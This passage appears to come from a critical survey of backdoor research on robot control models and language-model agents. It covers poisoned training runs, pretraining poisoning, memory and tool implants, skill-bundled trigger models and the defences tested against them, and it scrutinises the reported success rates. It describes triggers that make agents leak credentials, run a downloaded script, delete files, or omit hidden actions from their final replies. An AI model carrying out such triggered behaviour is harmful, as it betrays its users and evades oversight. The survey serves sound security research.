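The attack is harder than the 1% figure suggests. The attacker needs the model's parameters to design the trigger and controls the later training, which someone who only contributes demonstrations cannot do. Trigger design seems to matter most. The full training method reached only 20% in the Spatial suite with the unoptimised object, whereas the optimised object reached 69% with a single add-on trained on all the data.

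### A backdoor that an instruction can cancel

Syeda and Elmahallawy (2026), in *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, consider an attacker who wants to leave a physical trigger in place and still decide when it works. In one version, the trigger is a particular starting pose of the robot arm. One code word at the end of the instruction activates the backdoor, and another cancels it. Half of the poisoned demonstrations pair the pose and the activating word with a failure movement, and the other half pair the same pose and the cancelling word with normal movements. A second design combines a pose with an image pattern and uses no code words, and a third requires the pose, the image pattern and the activating word together.

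The attacker poisons 20% of the demonstrations. In tests on recordings from a small robot arm, the two versions with code words predicted the failure movement in 63% to 71% of triggered frames, and in no frames when the instruction contained the cancelling word. The version without code words was less reliable. On one of the two datasets, it activated slightly more often with an incomplete trigger (46%) than with the complete one (43%).

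These figures come from 100 recorded frames per dataset. A trial counts as a success if the first predicted movement is close enough to the failure movement, so no robot had to act on the prediction. With OpenVLA on the LIBERO suites, the attack's success rate ranged from 24% to 50% for the versions with code words. OpenVLA does not receive joint positions, so the researchers wrote the pose into the instruction as text. The LIBERO results are therefore weak evidence about whether a physical pose would work as a trigger.

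The claims about stealth also need caution. An outlier detector flagged only 1% to 18% of the predictions, but a test for shifts in the distribution of actions easily detected both versions on the recorded data. These results are hard to reconcile if both describe the activated backdoor, and the low figures may partly reflect predictions made when the backdoor was cancelled. Repeating a triggered input also exposed the backdoor, because the model usually gave the same abnormal response twice.

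### Tests on physical robots

Syeda and Elmahallawy show a physical robot arm that drifts sideways and misses an object, but they scripted these movements by hand. They left testing a poisoned model on the arm to future work.

Li and colleagues ran BackdoorVLA on a physical robot arm with seven joints. They trained two backdoored π0-fast models, using a blue cube and a phrase as the trigger. The normal task was to put a blue cup on a plate. When triggered, one model was meant to throw a piece of fried chicken into a rubbish bin instead, and the other to put the chicken on the plate. The attack succeeded in 50% of trials.

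The trials of the 1% attack are more detailed. Huang and colleagues trained one π0.5 model on four tasks, with 200 clean and two poisoned demonstrations per task. The trigger was an extra blue cup in the scene, and the robot was supposed to place it on a white plate.

| User's task | Clean model, normal | Backdoored model, normal | Backdoored model, target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue bowl onto white plate | 75% | 70% | 60% |
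| Toy apple into blue bowl | 70% | 70% | 40% |
| Yellow cup into blue tray | 70% | 70% | 60% |
| Toy apple from bowl to tray | 35% | 30% | 70% |
| All tasks | 62.5% | 60% | 57.5% |

The robot completed the attacker's task in 46 of 80 trials and failed the user's task in 72. Each task had only 20 trials, so the differences between tasks may be due to chance. The 90% failure rate overstates the disruption, because even the clean model failed 37.5% of its tasks when the blue cup was absent. The 46 completions of the attacker's task are stronger evidence that the attack worked, since a robot is unlikely to complete an unrequested task by accident. Trials of the clean model with the cup in view would have shown how often that happens.

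The physical evidence for Daze consisted of individual runs. The arm experiments add repeated trials and show that a backdoor can make a real arm complete a multi-step task, though much less reliably than in simulation.

### Lighting, viewpoint and defences

An attacker can easily put a blue cup on a table, but blue cups are also common in kitchens. The owner will soon notice the backdoor if any blue cup activates it, but the attacker may have trouble activating a backdoor that responds only to one cup from one angle. The main experiments with the 1% attack do not show how specific the trigger is, since they did not vary the lighting or camera angle or test similar cups. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not explored unfamiliar environments or arrangements of objects.

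Simulations give only limited evidence. BadVLA worked about equally well with a patch in the centre, top left or bottom right of the image, and a patch covering 1% of the image was only moderately less effective than larger ones. However, moving a flat patch is a much easier test than moving a camera.

Simple defences helped only a little. On OpenVLA-OFT in the Spatial suite, the 1% attack's success rate fell from 86% to 77% after 1,000 steps of training on clean demonstrations, and to 73% after 5,000. Compressing the camera images lowered it to 75%, and blurring them lowered it to 73%. The robot's success rate on normal tasks also fell slightly each time, from 95% to between 90% and 95%, so the attack may have succeeded less often partly because the robot performed worse overall. *BadVLA* likewise reports that image compression and added noise did not stop its attack.

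Customers often fine-tune a downloaded model for their own robot. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) describes backdoors designed to persist through this training. A customer who fine-tunes the model on clean demonstrations therefore still needs to test it with unfamiliar objects in view, even if it performs well on the intended tasks.

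## Backdoors trained into language-model agents, 2024–2026

Many language-model agents, like vision-language-action models, learn by imitating recorded runs, so poisoned examples can plant a backdoor in them too. The requests they receive, their reasoning, their tool calls and the tool results are all text. An attacker can therefore present the trigger without a camera or a physical object, and can alter any step between the user's request and the final answer.

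### Three ways to poison a run

Yang, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents*, set out the possibilities for agents that follow ReAct, a common design in which the model writes a short thought before each action. Let $q$ be the user's request, $ta_i$ the thought and action at step $i$, and $o_i$ the observation that comes back, such as a page of search results. Then

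$$ta_i \sim \pi_\theta(ta_i \mid q,\ ta_{<i},\ o_{<i}), \qquad o_i = O(ta_i)$$

where $O$ is the environment and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. The last step, $ta_N$, contains the final answer. Training on a recorded run of $N$ steps makes the whole sequence more probable by raising

$$\prod_{i=1}^{N}\pi_\theta(ta_i \mid q,\ ta_{<i},\ o_{<i})$$

An attacker can change any factor in this product, whereas a chatbot that answers in one step has only one factor to change. Yang and colleagues describe three attacks:

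- **Query attack.** The trigger is in the user's request. When a user asks for sneakers, for example, the shopping agent searches only for Adidas sneakers. The bad behaviour can also start later in the run: an agent that should delete one file might list the directory as usual, then delete everything in it.
- **Observation attack.** The trigger is in a tool result. The agent searches normally, but buys Adidas sneakers whenever they appear in the results, even if another pair suits the user better.
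- **Thought attack.** The attacker changes the intermediate steps and leaves the final answer correct. For example, the agent sends every text to one particular translation service, which could keep a copy.

The table shows the poisoned runs without their observations. A hat marks each part that the attacker alters.

| Attack | Request | Steps before the attack | Steps during the attack | Final answer |
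|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | $\hat{q}$ | $ta_1,\dots,ta_j$ (possibly none) | $\hat{ta}_{j+1},\dots,\hat{ta}_{N-1}$ | $\hat{ta}_N$ |
| Observation | $q$ | $ta_1,\dots,ta_j$ (at least one) | $\hat{ta}_{j+1},\dots,\hat{ta}_{N-1}$ | $\hat{ta}_N$ |
| Thought | $q$ | None | $\hat{ta}_1,\dots,\hat{ta}_{N-1}$ | $ta_N$ |

### Results in shopping and translation

Yang and colleagues tested the first two attacks on WebShop, a simulated online shop. They fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on six kinds of agent task, including about 350 shopping runs. They then added up to 50 poisoned shopping runs and tested the agent on 100 requests for sneakers. They measured success as the share of test runs in which the agent's thoughts and actions showed the attacker's behaviour.

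| Poisoned runs | Share of all training data | Share of shopping data | Query attack: success | Observation attack: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 9% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 1.4% | 37% | 17% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 2.8% | 51% | 48% |
| 20 | 1.1% | 5.4% | 73% | 49% |
| 30 | 1.6% | 7.9% | 83% | 50% |
| 40 | 2.1% | 10.2% | 100% | 78% |
| 50 | 2.6% | 12.5% | 100% | 78% |

The observation attack was harder to plant, possibly because the agent has to detect the brand on a page of other products. The 9% in the first row comes from clean agents that happened to choose Adidas, so the poisoning accounts for about 69 of the 78 percentage points.

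The backdoored agents still completed most purchases, but their purchases matched users' requests less closely. With 50 poisoned runs in the training data, agents averaged 48 on sneaker requests under the query attack and 40 under the observation attack. Agents trained on 50 additional clean runs averaged 62 and 55 on the same requests.

For the thought attack, Yang and colleagues used 80 translation examples and three translation tools. As they raised the share of examples that used the target tool from zero to 100%, the agent chose that tool more often, while completing about as many tasks as a clean agent. However, a developer who preferred that tool would produce the same training data. The experiment shows that an attacker can steer an agent's choice of tools, but the only trigger is the task.

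Shoppers use the word "sneakers" too often for it to count as a trojan trigger under Vassilev and colleagues' definition. Yang and colleagues choose a common word deliberately, so that ordinary users activate the backdoor and the attacker profits without doing anything further. But anyone who tests the agent on a few sneaker requests may notice that it always buys the same brand.

### BadAgent

*BadAgent* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2024) tested more obviously harmful actions. The attacker fine-tunes a model and releases it for others to use, then either types the trigger into the agent's input (an active attack) or leaves it somewhere the agent will look (a passive attack).

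They planted backdoors in three agent models with 6 to 13 billion parameters, using two fine-tuning methods that update only a small part of the network. The table gives the range of success rates across the six combinations of model and method.

| Task | Trigger | Malicious action | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Phrase in the instruction | Download and run a harmful file | 85–100% |
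| Web navigation | Invisible button on a page | Click the button | 91–100% |
| Web shopping | Particular product in the shop | Buy the product | 94–100% |

The original models never took these actions when given the trigger, and the backdoored models never took them without it. This is good evidence that the fine-tuning caused the behaviour.

Wang and colleagues say the attack needs little poisoned data, at most 500 examples, but in their main experiments they poisoned 50% of the training data for each task. Poisoning that share is easy for a model supplier but impossible for someone who contributes a few examples to a shared dataset.

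Lower poisoning rates gave mixed results. On the operating-system task, with a poisoning rate of 20%, the attack on the six-billion-parameter model succeeded 35% of the time with one fine-tuning method and 100% with the other. The poisoning rates are hard to interpret, because the paper's results for 100% are identical to those of the main experiments, which supposedly used 50%. The rates in this test may therefore be shares of the poisoned half of the data.

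The tests were probably small too, because every success rate on the operating-system task is a multiple of 5% and every measure of normal performance in web navigation is a multiple of one thirteenth. If the web-navigation test had only 13 scored steps, one step would change the result by almost eight percentage points, and a modest loss of normal performance would be hard to detect.

The *BadAgent* backdoors survived further training on clean examples, and still succeeded at least 90% of the time in the operating-system and shopping tasks. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) covers a broader set of experiments, in which later fine-tuning erased some backdoors, weakened others, left some intact and redirected others into different behaviour. The *BadAgent* results therefore do not reliably predict what happens when a customer fine-tunes a model.

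### A backdoor in the tools instead of the model

*DemonAgent* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that leaves the language model unchanged. The attacker splits a malicious program into fragments and hides them in several of the agent's tools. As the agent works, these tools add disguised fragments to its memory. If the agent has called the tools in the right order by the end of the task, additional software reassembles the program and runs it.

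Zhu and colleagues report a 100% attack success rate against GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-14B on nine groups of tasks. This uniform success is less surprising given that ordinary software stores, reassembles and runs the fragments. The agent only has to call the right tools, and the attacker designs the requests that lead it to do so. GPT-4o audited the agents' memory and results and detected none of the attacks, but it did not inspect the tools' source code, where a reviewer might have found the fragments. In the experiments, the malicious program only wrote private data to a file, to simulate sending it to a website.

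In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) separates backdoors in a model's parameters from implants in the software around it, because they leave different evidence and need different remedies. For example, replacing the language model would remove BadAgent's backdoor but not DemonAgent's.

### Poisoned records of agents at work

Boisvert and colleagues compared their attack on a teacher agent through a compromised web page with two more direct attacks, in which the attacker supplies either the training data or a backdoored model. Their agents had three to eight billion parameters and performed customer-service and web-browsing tasks.

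The compromised environment added 200 poisoned examples to 4,000 in the customer-service data (5%) and 1,242 to about 54,000 in the browsing data (2.3%). These poisoning rates are far below those in *BadAgent*. All three attacks worked, and the agents leaked private information in more than 80% of tasks. Boisvert and colleagues also planted a backdoor that redirected the agent and stopped it from doing its job, so the method isn't limited to data leaks.

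Agents that write software can do more damage because they often run commands with the user's permissions. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who publishes a modified coding model. The trigger reaches the model through a tool result, such as the contents of a file the agent reads. The model then issues a correctly formatted but malicious tool call, which the surrounding software carries out like any other. Some of these actions end the user's task, for example by deleting the project. Others run alongside the normal work, and the agent can leave them out of its final reply.

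Fine-tuning on poisoned runs planted the backdoor but made the models worse at programming. The poison was only partly responsible, since Syros and colleagues cite a finding that even clean fine-tuning can lower small coding models' scores on agent tasks by about five points. To restore the lost skill, they added a second training stage, which used reinforcement learning on ordinary programming tasks. Some of the backdoored models then outperformed the original on standard tests, which would give users a reason to download them.

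In tests across two models, three coding programs and three kinds of malicious action, the highest success rate was 96.2%. An attacker could make the backdoor work in several coding programs or restrict it to one. The poisoned examples included reasoning in which the model acknowledged the trigger, and the attack almost never worked without this reasoning. Someone who read the model's reasoning might therefore notice the backdoor when it activated.

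*Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) summarises two other attacks from the same year. In Back-Reveal, by Zhang and Pei, a trigger based on meaning makes the agent retrieve stored information about the user and send it out in what look like ordinary searches. The agent leaks a little more with each turn of the conversation. In SilentCall, by Pallakonda and colleagues, the trigger is the system clock reaching a chosen year. From then on, the agent adds a call that leaks passwords or other credentials to its normal tool call, which it did in at least 99.6% of triggered requests. Nobody has to deliver this trigger, and a test before the chosen year would not activate it unless the tester changed the clock.

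These are all laboratory results. Matsuoka reviewed public evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found no documented case of an attacker planting a dormant condition in many agents and later activating it to cause widespread destruction. He searched for this complete sequence, so his review does not rule out smaller attacks.

### Poisoning the text that a model first learns from

Developers usually choose their fine-tuning data carefully, but pretraining, the first stage of training, uses an enormous amount of text from the public web, to which anyone can contribute. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked whether an attacker who can only add text to the pretraining data, and who knows nothing about the model's design or later training, could still control an agent built from the model.

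They built complete agents to find out:

1. They trained three models from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text. Tokens are the words and parts of words that a model reads. The models used the Qwen3 design and had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The attacker's documents made up 0.1% of the text.
2. They fine-tuned each model on about 144,000 clean examples, including many command-line tasks.
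3. They trained it to prefer safe answers, using 9,369 pairs of better and worse responses.
4. They applied reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks, with a program checking each result.

The finished agent turns a plain-English request into a command for the computer to run. The attacker wants it to produce one that downloads and runs a script from a fixed address.

Hu and colleagues compared two triggers. One was a rare string, which they placed in a message or log excerpt attached to an unrelated task. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name. Such a path could occur naturally on that company's computers, so the attacker would not have to deliver the trigger.

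The agent answered each of about 1,000 test requests per trigger 32 times. The table gives results for the more effective of two kinds of poisoned document, averaged over three training runs. The first three columns of results show the share of requests for which at least one of the 32 answers contained the malicious command. The last column shows the share of all answers that contained it.

| Trigger | Parameters | After fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning (range) | Share of single answers |
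|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 0.6 billion | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% (0.5–30.6%) | 0.7% |
| File path | 1.7 billion | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% (24.4–83.5%) | 10.9% |
| File path | 4 billion | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% (87.9–96.7%) | 50.9% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% (0.0–3.6%) | 0.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% (0.3–9.4%) | 0.4% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% (3.8–20.0%) | 1.8% |

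The backdoor survived all three stages of clean training. Models trained without the poison never produced the command. The poisoned models performed about as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks. The largest poisoned agents began their answers with the right command in 67.2% of tests, compared with 64.6% for the clean agent.

Counting a request as successful if any of its 32 answers contains the command makes sense if the attacker gets many attempts, but it doesn't show how unevenly the successes are spread across requests. In one of the largest models, 4.0% of single answers to requests with the rare string contained the command. If every answer had that chance independently, about 73% of requests would have produced the command at least once in 32 answers, but only 20% did. The successes were therefore concentrated in a minority of requests, and repeating a request that keeps failing probably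 helps the attacker much less than trying a different one.

### What the two triggers show

Part of the gap between 92.7% for the file path and 10.5% for the rare string may come from the different kinds of request used in the two tests. The requests with file paths were about setting up systems, and the published example asks for a remote setup script, to which downloading and running a script is a natural response. For the rare string, Hu and colleagues removed requests to download or install anything, because these might have prompted the command on their own.

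The file-path test also lacks an important control, because Hu and colleagues don't report trying the setup requests with a different company's name in the path. They did run a similar control for the rare-string requests, and without the trigger the poisoned models produced the malicious command in at most 0.06% of answers. The file-path backdoor worked equally well on paths the models had seen in training and on new ones, which the researchers take as evidence that the models learned the general pattern. But the same result would occur if the models were responding partly to setup requests in general. The backdoor is real, since clean models never gave the attacker's address, but it is unclear how specific the trigger is.

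The agents also took only one step per task, both in reinforcement learning and in the tests. Hu and colleagues searched the text of each answer for the malicious command but did not run it. A language model checked a sample of these answers and rated the command as working in 98.5% of the file-path tests and 93.7% of the rare-string tests. The experiment is good evidence that a poisoned model will write the command, but it does not show how the backdoor behaves in a long task, where the agent reads many tool results and the trigger may have appeared thousands of words earlier.

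### Why stating a rule worked better than demonstrating it

Hu and colleagues tried two kinds of poisoned document. The first kind is an invented conversation in which a user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the malicious command. The second kind states in ordinary prose, for example in a technical note, that the command belongs with the trigger. Another language model wrote both kinds on thousands of topics.

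Stating the rule was much more effective than giving demonstrations. After all the training stages, the stated rule gave the largest models a success rate of 92.7% with the file path and 10.5% with the rare string, compared with 3.2% and 0.0% for the demonstrations.

The researchers suggest that demonstrations teach a way of responding, which later training on clean conversations can easily overwrite, while a stated rule becomes part of what the model believes about the world. Later training teaches the agent to use a command line but never contradicts the false belief, so the agent can apply it in a format that the poisoned documents never used. This explanation builds on earlier work in which models trained on documents containing invented facts came to act on them.

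The results are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. With the file path, the demonstrations succeeded 3.3% of the time in the largest models after fine-tuning and 3.2% at the end, so the last two stages did not cause the low success rate. Either the fine-tuning overwrote the backdoor or the models never learned it in a form that carried over. The demonstrations used 32 public conversation formats but not the finished agent's, because the attacker would not know which format the developer would choose. They also came in 20 writing styles, while the stated rules came in 50. Comparing equally varied demonstrations and rules, and testing demonstrations in the agent's own format, would help distinguish these explanations.

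Either way, a developer who filters for fake conversations or suspicious command-line transcripts would miss the more effective kind of poison.

### Model size, low poisoning rates and a fixed command

With the stated rule, average success rose with model size for both triggers. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through later training, and expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable. That is a long extrapolation from three model sizes, the largest with 4 billion parameters. Results also varied widely between training runs of models of the same size. With the file path, success ranged from 24% to 84% across the three runs at 1.7 billion parameters. With the rare string, the best run at that size did better than the worst run at 4 billion.

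The abstract follows the 92% figure with the claim that the attack on the largest model still succeeds at a poisoning rate of 0.0005%. But that result comes from tests with the rare string, not the file path. The table shows these tests, with one training run at each rate.

| Poisoning rate (share of tokens) | Poisoned documents | At least one success in 32 | Share of single answers |
|---|---|---|---|
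| 0.1% | About 500,000 | 20.0% | 3.96% |
| 0.01% | 50,000 | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 0.0005% | 2,500 | 1.4% | 0.07% |

At the lowest rate, the attack worked on 14 of 1,000 requests, or in about 22 of 32,000 answers. The same tasks never produced the command without the trigger, so the backdoor was probably present but very weak. The attack succeeded more often with 2,500 documents than with 50,000, which Hu and colleagues attribute to random variation between runs. The table shows the most successful of the three runs at 0.1%, so it exaggerates the initial drop.

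Other single runs show how uncertain these figures are. A model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 40 billion tokens with 50,000 poisoned documents, reached 20.8% with the rare string, more than twice the best result for models of that size trained on 100 billion tokens at four times the poisoning rate. With only 250 poisoned documents, the attack failed at every model size tested, including 4 billion parameters with the file path. Hu and colleagues did not test the file path on the largest model at any poisoning rate between 0.00005% and 0.1%, so they cannot say how much poisoned data their most effective attack needs.

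In this experiment, a poisoning rate of 0.1% was 100 million tokens, and in a corpus of 10 trillion tokens it would be 10 billion. Souly and colleagues had earlier found that a nearly constant number of documents could plant simpler behaviours, whatever the size of the corpus, but nobody has shown this for agent actions. The researchers in this experiment also added the poisoned documents to an already filtered dataset, so the documents did not have to pass the filters.

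The malicious command is always the same string, but the attacker can change the script at the address it contains at any time, so one planted association can lead to many kinds of harm. A fixed command is easier to memorise than behaviour that depends on the situation. Hu and colleagues leave open whether poisoned web text could teach an agent to write commands suited to a particular computer, or to insert subtle security flaws into whatever software it is editing.

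### Poisoned reinforcement training

In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, reinforcement learning lowered the success rate slightly or left it almost unchanged. Boisvert and colleagues likewise found that it made their agents better at normal tasks without removing the backdoor. Both groups used GRPO, a training method in which the model attempts the same task several times and learns from comparing the attempts. In one version, the advantage of attempt $i$ out of $K$ is its reward minus the average reward of the others:

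$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r_j$$

Suppose an agent attempts a task 16 times, completes it in 12 attempts, and leaks private data in eight of those 12. If the reward depends only on completing the task, each successful attempt has an advantage of $1 - 11/15$, or about 0.27, which is its reward minus the average reward of the other 15 attempts. The advantage is the same whether or not the attempt leaked data, so training reinforces the leak as much as the correct steps around it. If the trigger never appears during training, no attempt contains the leak, and training does not directly discourage it.

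An attacker could also plant a backdoor during reinforcement learning. In the form now common for reasoning models, a program checks whether each answer is correct, and there are no example answers to poison. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) describes an attack that poisons only the prompts and hardly affects the model's performance on its training tasks. When the trigger appears, the model answers harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. In *bi-GRPO* (2025), an attacker who controls the training designs the rewards to plant a similar backdoor. Both attacks change only what the model writes and do not make an agent take harmful actions with tools.

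*Kerkoporta* comes closer, because its attacker trains coding agents with reinforcement learning and can adjust the reward to make the backdoor more or less effective. But the poisoned examples plant the backdoor first, and the reinforcement learning is mainly meant to repair the damage they do to normal performance.

No published study seems to have planted a harmful action in a language-model agent by poisoning only the rewards or the environment during someone else's reinforcement training. Daze shows that a dishonest simulator can plant one in a robot's controller without changing the rewards. The supplier of a practice website or programming tasks would have similar control over what an agent experiences, but it is unclear whether the attack would work on a language model. A language model rarely produces one exact malicious command by chance, so the altered environment may have nothing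 to reinforce.

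## Backdoors in an agent's memory, tools and skills, 2024–2026

An agent can carry hidden behaviour even if nobody has tampered with its language model. Agents look up past cases, keep notes about their users, read project files and install software, all of which can influence their actions. An attacker who can alter one of these doesn't need access to the model's training to plant a backdoor.

### Records that only a trigger retrieves

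Many agents store earlier requests with the actions that solved them. When a new request arrives, an embedding model turns it into a list of numbers, and the agent looks up the stored requests with the most similar numbers. It adds those requests and their actions to the prompt as examples to follow. This is a form of retrieval-augmented generation.

Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentPoison*, showed how to attack this lookup with a handful of records. Each poisoned record contains an ordinary request with the trigger added, paired with an example that leads to the attacker's action. Triggered requests have to retrieve these records, and ordinary requests must not. The attacker therefore searches for a trigger $t$ that minimises

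$$-\frac{1}{N|Q|}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{q\in Q}\lVert E(q\oplus t)-c_n\rVert \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\lVert E(q\oplus t)-\bar{E}\rVert$$

where $Q$ is a sample of ordinary requests, $E(q\oplus t)$ is the embedding of request $q$ with the trigger added, $c_1,\dots,c_N$ are the centres of clusters of ordinary requests, and $\bar{E}$ is the average embedding of the triggered requests. The first term pushes triggered requests away from ordinary ones, and the second pulls them towards each other. The search also favours triggers that read naturally and lead the model to the target action.

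For example, suppose embeddings are points on a line and all ordinary requests lie between 0 and 10. If the trigger moves every request to about 50, the poisoned records lie there too. An agent that retrieves the three nearest records will then find only poisoned ones, even if the database contains thousands of others.

The attack was tested on a driving agent, a question-answering agent and an agent that manages health records. The table averages the results over two language models and two kinds of retrieval system. "Retrieval" means that every record the agent retrieved was poisoned.

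| Agent | Poisoned records | Retrieval | Target action after retrieval | Final harmful effect | Normal accuracy, clean database | Normal accuracy, poisoned database |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 20 of 23,000 | 81.2% | 80.3% | 57.5% | 87.7% | 87.4% |
| Question answering | 4 of 10,000 | 63.8% | 43.1% | 68.5% | 56.2% | 54.5% |
| Health records | 2 of 700 | 98.4% | 54.7% | 61.6% | 53.8% | 55.8% |

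According to the abstract, the average success rate was above 80% on each agent with less than 0.1% of records poisoned. However, the 80% figure matches the average for retrieval, and the average for the final harmful effect was 62.6%. The poisoning rate for the health-record agent was nearly 0.3%, which is above the limit given in the abstract.

Even the 62.6% may overstate what the poisoned records achieve. For the question-answering agent, any wrong or unhelpful answer counts as a harmful effect, and this agent often answered wrongly without an attack. In one test of the health-record agent, the records retrieved were all poisoned 31% of the time with an older attack and every time with AgentPoison, yet both attacks led to the deletion of data in 65.6% of tests. Chen and colleagues do not report success rates for the same triggers with a clean database, which would show how much of the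 effect comes from the poisoning.

The poisoned records can be hard to spot. For the driving agent, they were real cases in which the car was right to stop, with the trigger added to the description, so a reviewer would find no wrong action in them. The attacker must both write to the database and get the trigger into a later request. Rewording each request before the lookup cut the attack's success rate on the health-record agent from 58% to 17%, but barely changed it on two other agents.

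### Comparing attacks on planning, memory and tools

Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BackdoorAgent*, ran AgentPoison and six other attacks in a common test system. They divide an agent's work into three stages: planning, looking things up in memory, and using tools. If $x_t$ is the text the model can see at step $t$, then

$$x_{t+1} = x_t \cup \{p_t,\ m_t,\ o_t\}$$

where $p_t$ is the plan, $m_t$ the retrieved memory and $o_t$ the tool result. A trigger that enters at any stage therefore stays in view and can influence later steps.

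For agents built on GPT models, attacks succeeded in an average of 43.58% of triggered runs when they targeted planning, 77.97% when they targeted memory and 60.28% when they targeted tools. An attack succeeded if the agent did what the attacker wanted, and the averages cover GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini in coding, question answering and driving. The abstract describes these figures as the persistence of triggers, but they do not measure persistence, because a run counts the same whether the trigger influenced one step or 20. The test system records every step, so it could be used to measure persistence.

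| Stage | Attacks included | Average success | Lowest and highest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | BadChain | 43.58% | 24%, 61% |
| Memory | PoisonedRAG, TrojanRAG, AgentPoison | 77.97% | 31%, 98% |
| Tools | AdvAgent, DemonAgent | 60.28% | 4%, 96% |

The averages depend heavily on which attacks represent each stage. Of the two tool attacks, AdvAgent averaged 88% and DemonAgent 33%. The averages also leave out web browsing, where none of the six attacks succeeded more than 9% of the time against GPT-4o mini. Memory attacks had the highest average in four of the five model families, but for Qwen models they led tool attacks by only one percentage point.

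### How long a poisoned memory lasts

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) measures persistence more directly. Its attacker can't write to the agent's memory and can only add text to one tool result, such as an email. If the text says the user wants invoices forwarded to a certain address, the agent may save this as a preference and apply it to every later invoice.

The agent, which used GPT-5.6 Luna, worked through a series of separate tasks with one of five memory systems. When the first task contained a simple poisoned message, the agent carried out the attacker's goal in 8% to 21% of the later tasks, depending on the memory system. After another language model refined the message for each system, the range was 9% to 46%.

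An agent that acts on a poisoned memory may also save a record of what it did, which becomes a second poisoned memory. With the refined messages, in 37% to 63% of the tasks where the agent retrieved any poisoned memory, it retrieved at least one of these later records. An owner who deletes only the original entry may therefore leave the behaviour in place.

A memory that already held about 50 harmless conversations offered some protection. In long runs that mixed several kinds of work, the attack then affected at most 5.3% of later tasks, because many other entries could be retrieved instead of the poison. It affected no later tasks with one memory system, Letta, but with another, Memora, 45% of runs still included at least one harmful action.

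### A small model inside a skill

A skill can include a small machine-learning model. In *BADSKILL* (Tie, Shi and colleagues, 2026), the attacker publishes a working skill whose bundled model triggers a hidden action when it receives a particular combination of ordinary settings. For example, a summarising skill might run the hidden action only when the user asks for bullet points, a formal tone and exactly 150 words.

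The attacker trains the bundled model on normal requests, triggered requests and near-misses that match all but one of the settings. If $p(q)$ is the model's estimate that request $q$ contains the trigger, the skill follows a simple rule:

$$\text{run the hidden action if } p(q)\ge\tau,\ \text{otherwise do the normal task}$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold that the attacker sets.

Tie and colleagues tested eight bundled models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters in a simulated agent system. Across eight skills, the hidden action ran in 97.5% to 99.5% of triggered requests on average, and it never ran with clean versions of the models. In the results for five of the backdoored skills, ordinary requests and near-misses were handled correctly at least 95.8% of the time. Combinations of two or three settings worked best. Spelling errors in 10% of the text lowered the success rate from 99% to 81%.

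These high success rates are not very surprising, because the attacker designs the skill and trains a model for this one decision. Tie and colleagues did not test any defences, so their results do not show whether the skill would pass a review. The bundled model hides the condition, but the skill's code still has to contain the harmful action. In the experiments, this action only wrote a marker file. If the code instead sent passwords to an outside server, a reviewer who found it could recognise it as harmful without knowing when it runs.

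### Harmless files that become instructions

An attack can also build up over several files. In an example from *From Prompt Injection to Persistent Control* (Tan, Dou and colleagues, 2026), a project note requires a diagnostic section in every release report, and a settings file later defines this section as text copied from the user's private notes. Neither file looks dangerous by itself, but when the user asks for a release report, the agent puts the private text into a shared document.

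Their benchmark, ClawTrojan, contains 339 attacks of this kind and 23 harmless or borderline cases. It simulates a workspace like that of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that works with local files. The attacker controls outside content that the agent reads, but not the user's requests, the installed skills or the model.

With GPT-5.4, 95.5% of the malicious steps succeeded, and every malicious step succeeded in 89.1% of the attacks. Attacks from two older prompt-injection benchmarks had success rates near zero on the same model. Tan and colleagues conclude that attacks spread over time are much harder for current models to recognise. This is plausible, but the comparison is uneven because they first ran each of their attacks on GPT-5.4 and repaired those that failed. They also used GLM-5.1 for a later check. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had no part in this process, so the 88.0% success rate on that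 model is better evidence that the attacks work in general.

### Checking where an instruction came from

Tan and colleagues also propose a defence, DASGuard, which checks each file change or outside action before the agent carries it out:

1. It labels content by origin. Text from the user or the system is trusted, and text from a web page or tool is not.
2. It applies a proposed file change to a temporary copy and looks for new text that could direct the agent later, such as a rule or a permission.
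3. It traces this text to its source and checks whether the user authorised it.
4. It removes or rewrites unauthorised instructions before saving the file, and blocks unauthorised outside actions completely.

The table compares it with the two best alternatives, using GPT-5.4.

| Defence | Malicious steps that succeeded | Attacks in which every malicious step succeeded | False alarms on harmless steps |
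|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.5% | 89.1% | 1.1% |
| PromptShield-8B | 88.7% | 77.9% | 3.3% |
| CaMeL | 74.3% | 52.5% | 5.4% |
| DASGuard | 15.8% | 5.9% | 13.0% |

Most of DASGuard's benefit comes from the labels. Without them, 92.7% of malicious steps succeeded, almost as many as with no defence, compared with 20.1% when only the record of earlier findings was removed. DASGuard therefore needs an agent system that can track where each piece of text came from, which may be difficult if the memory is a closed product.

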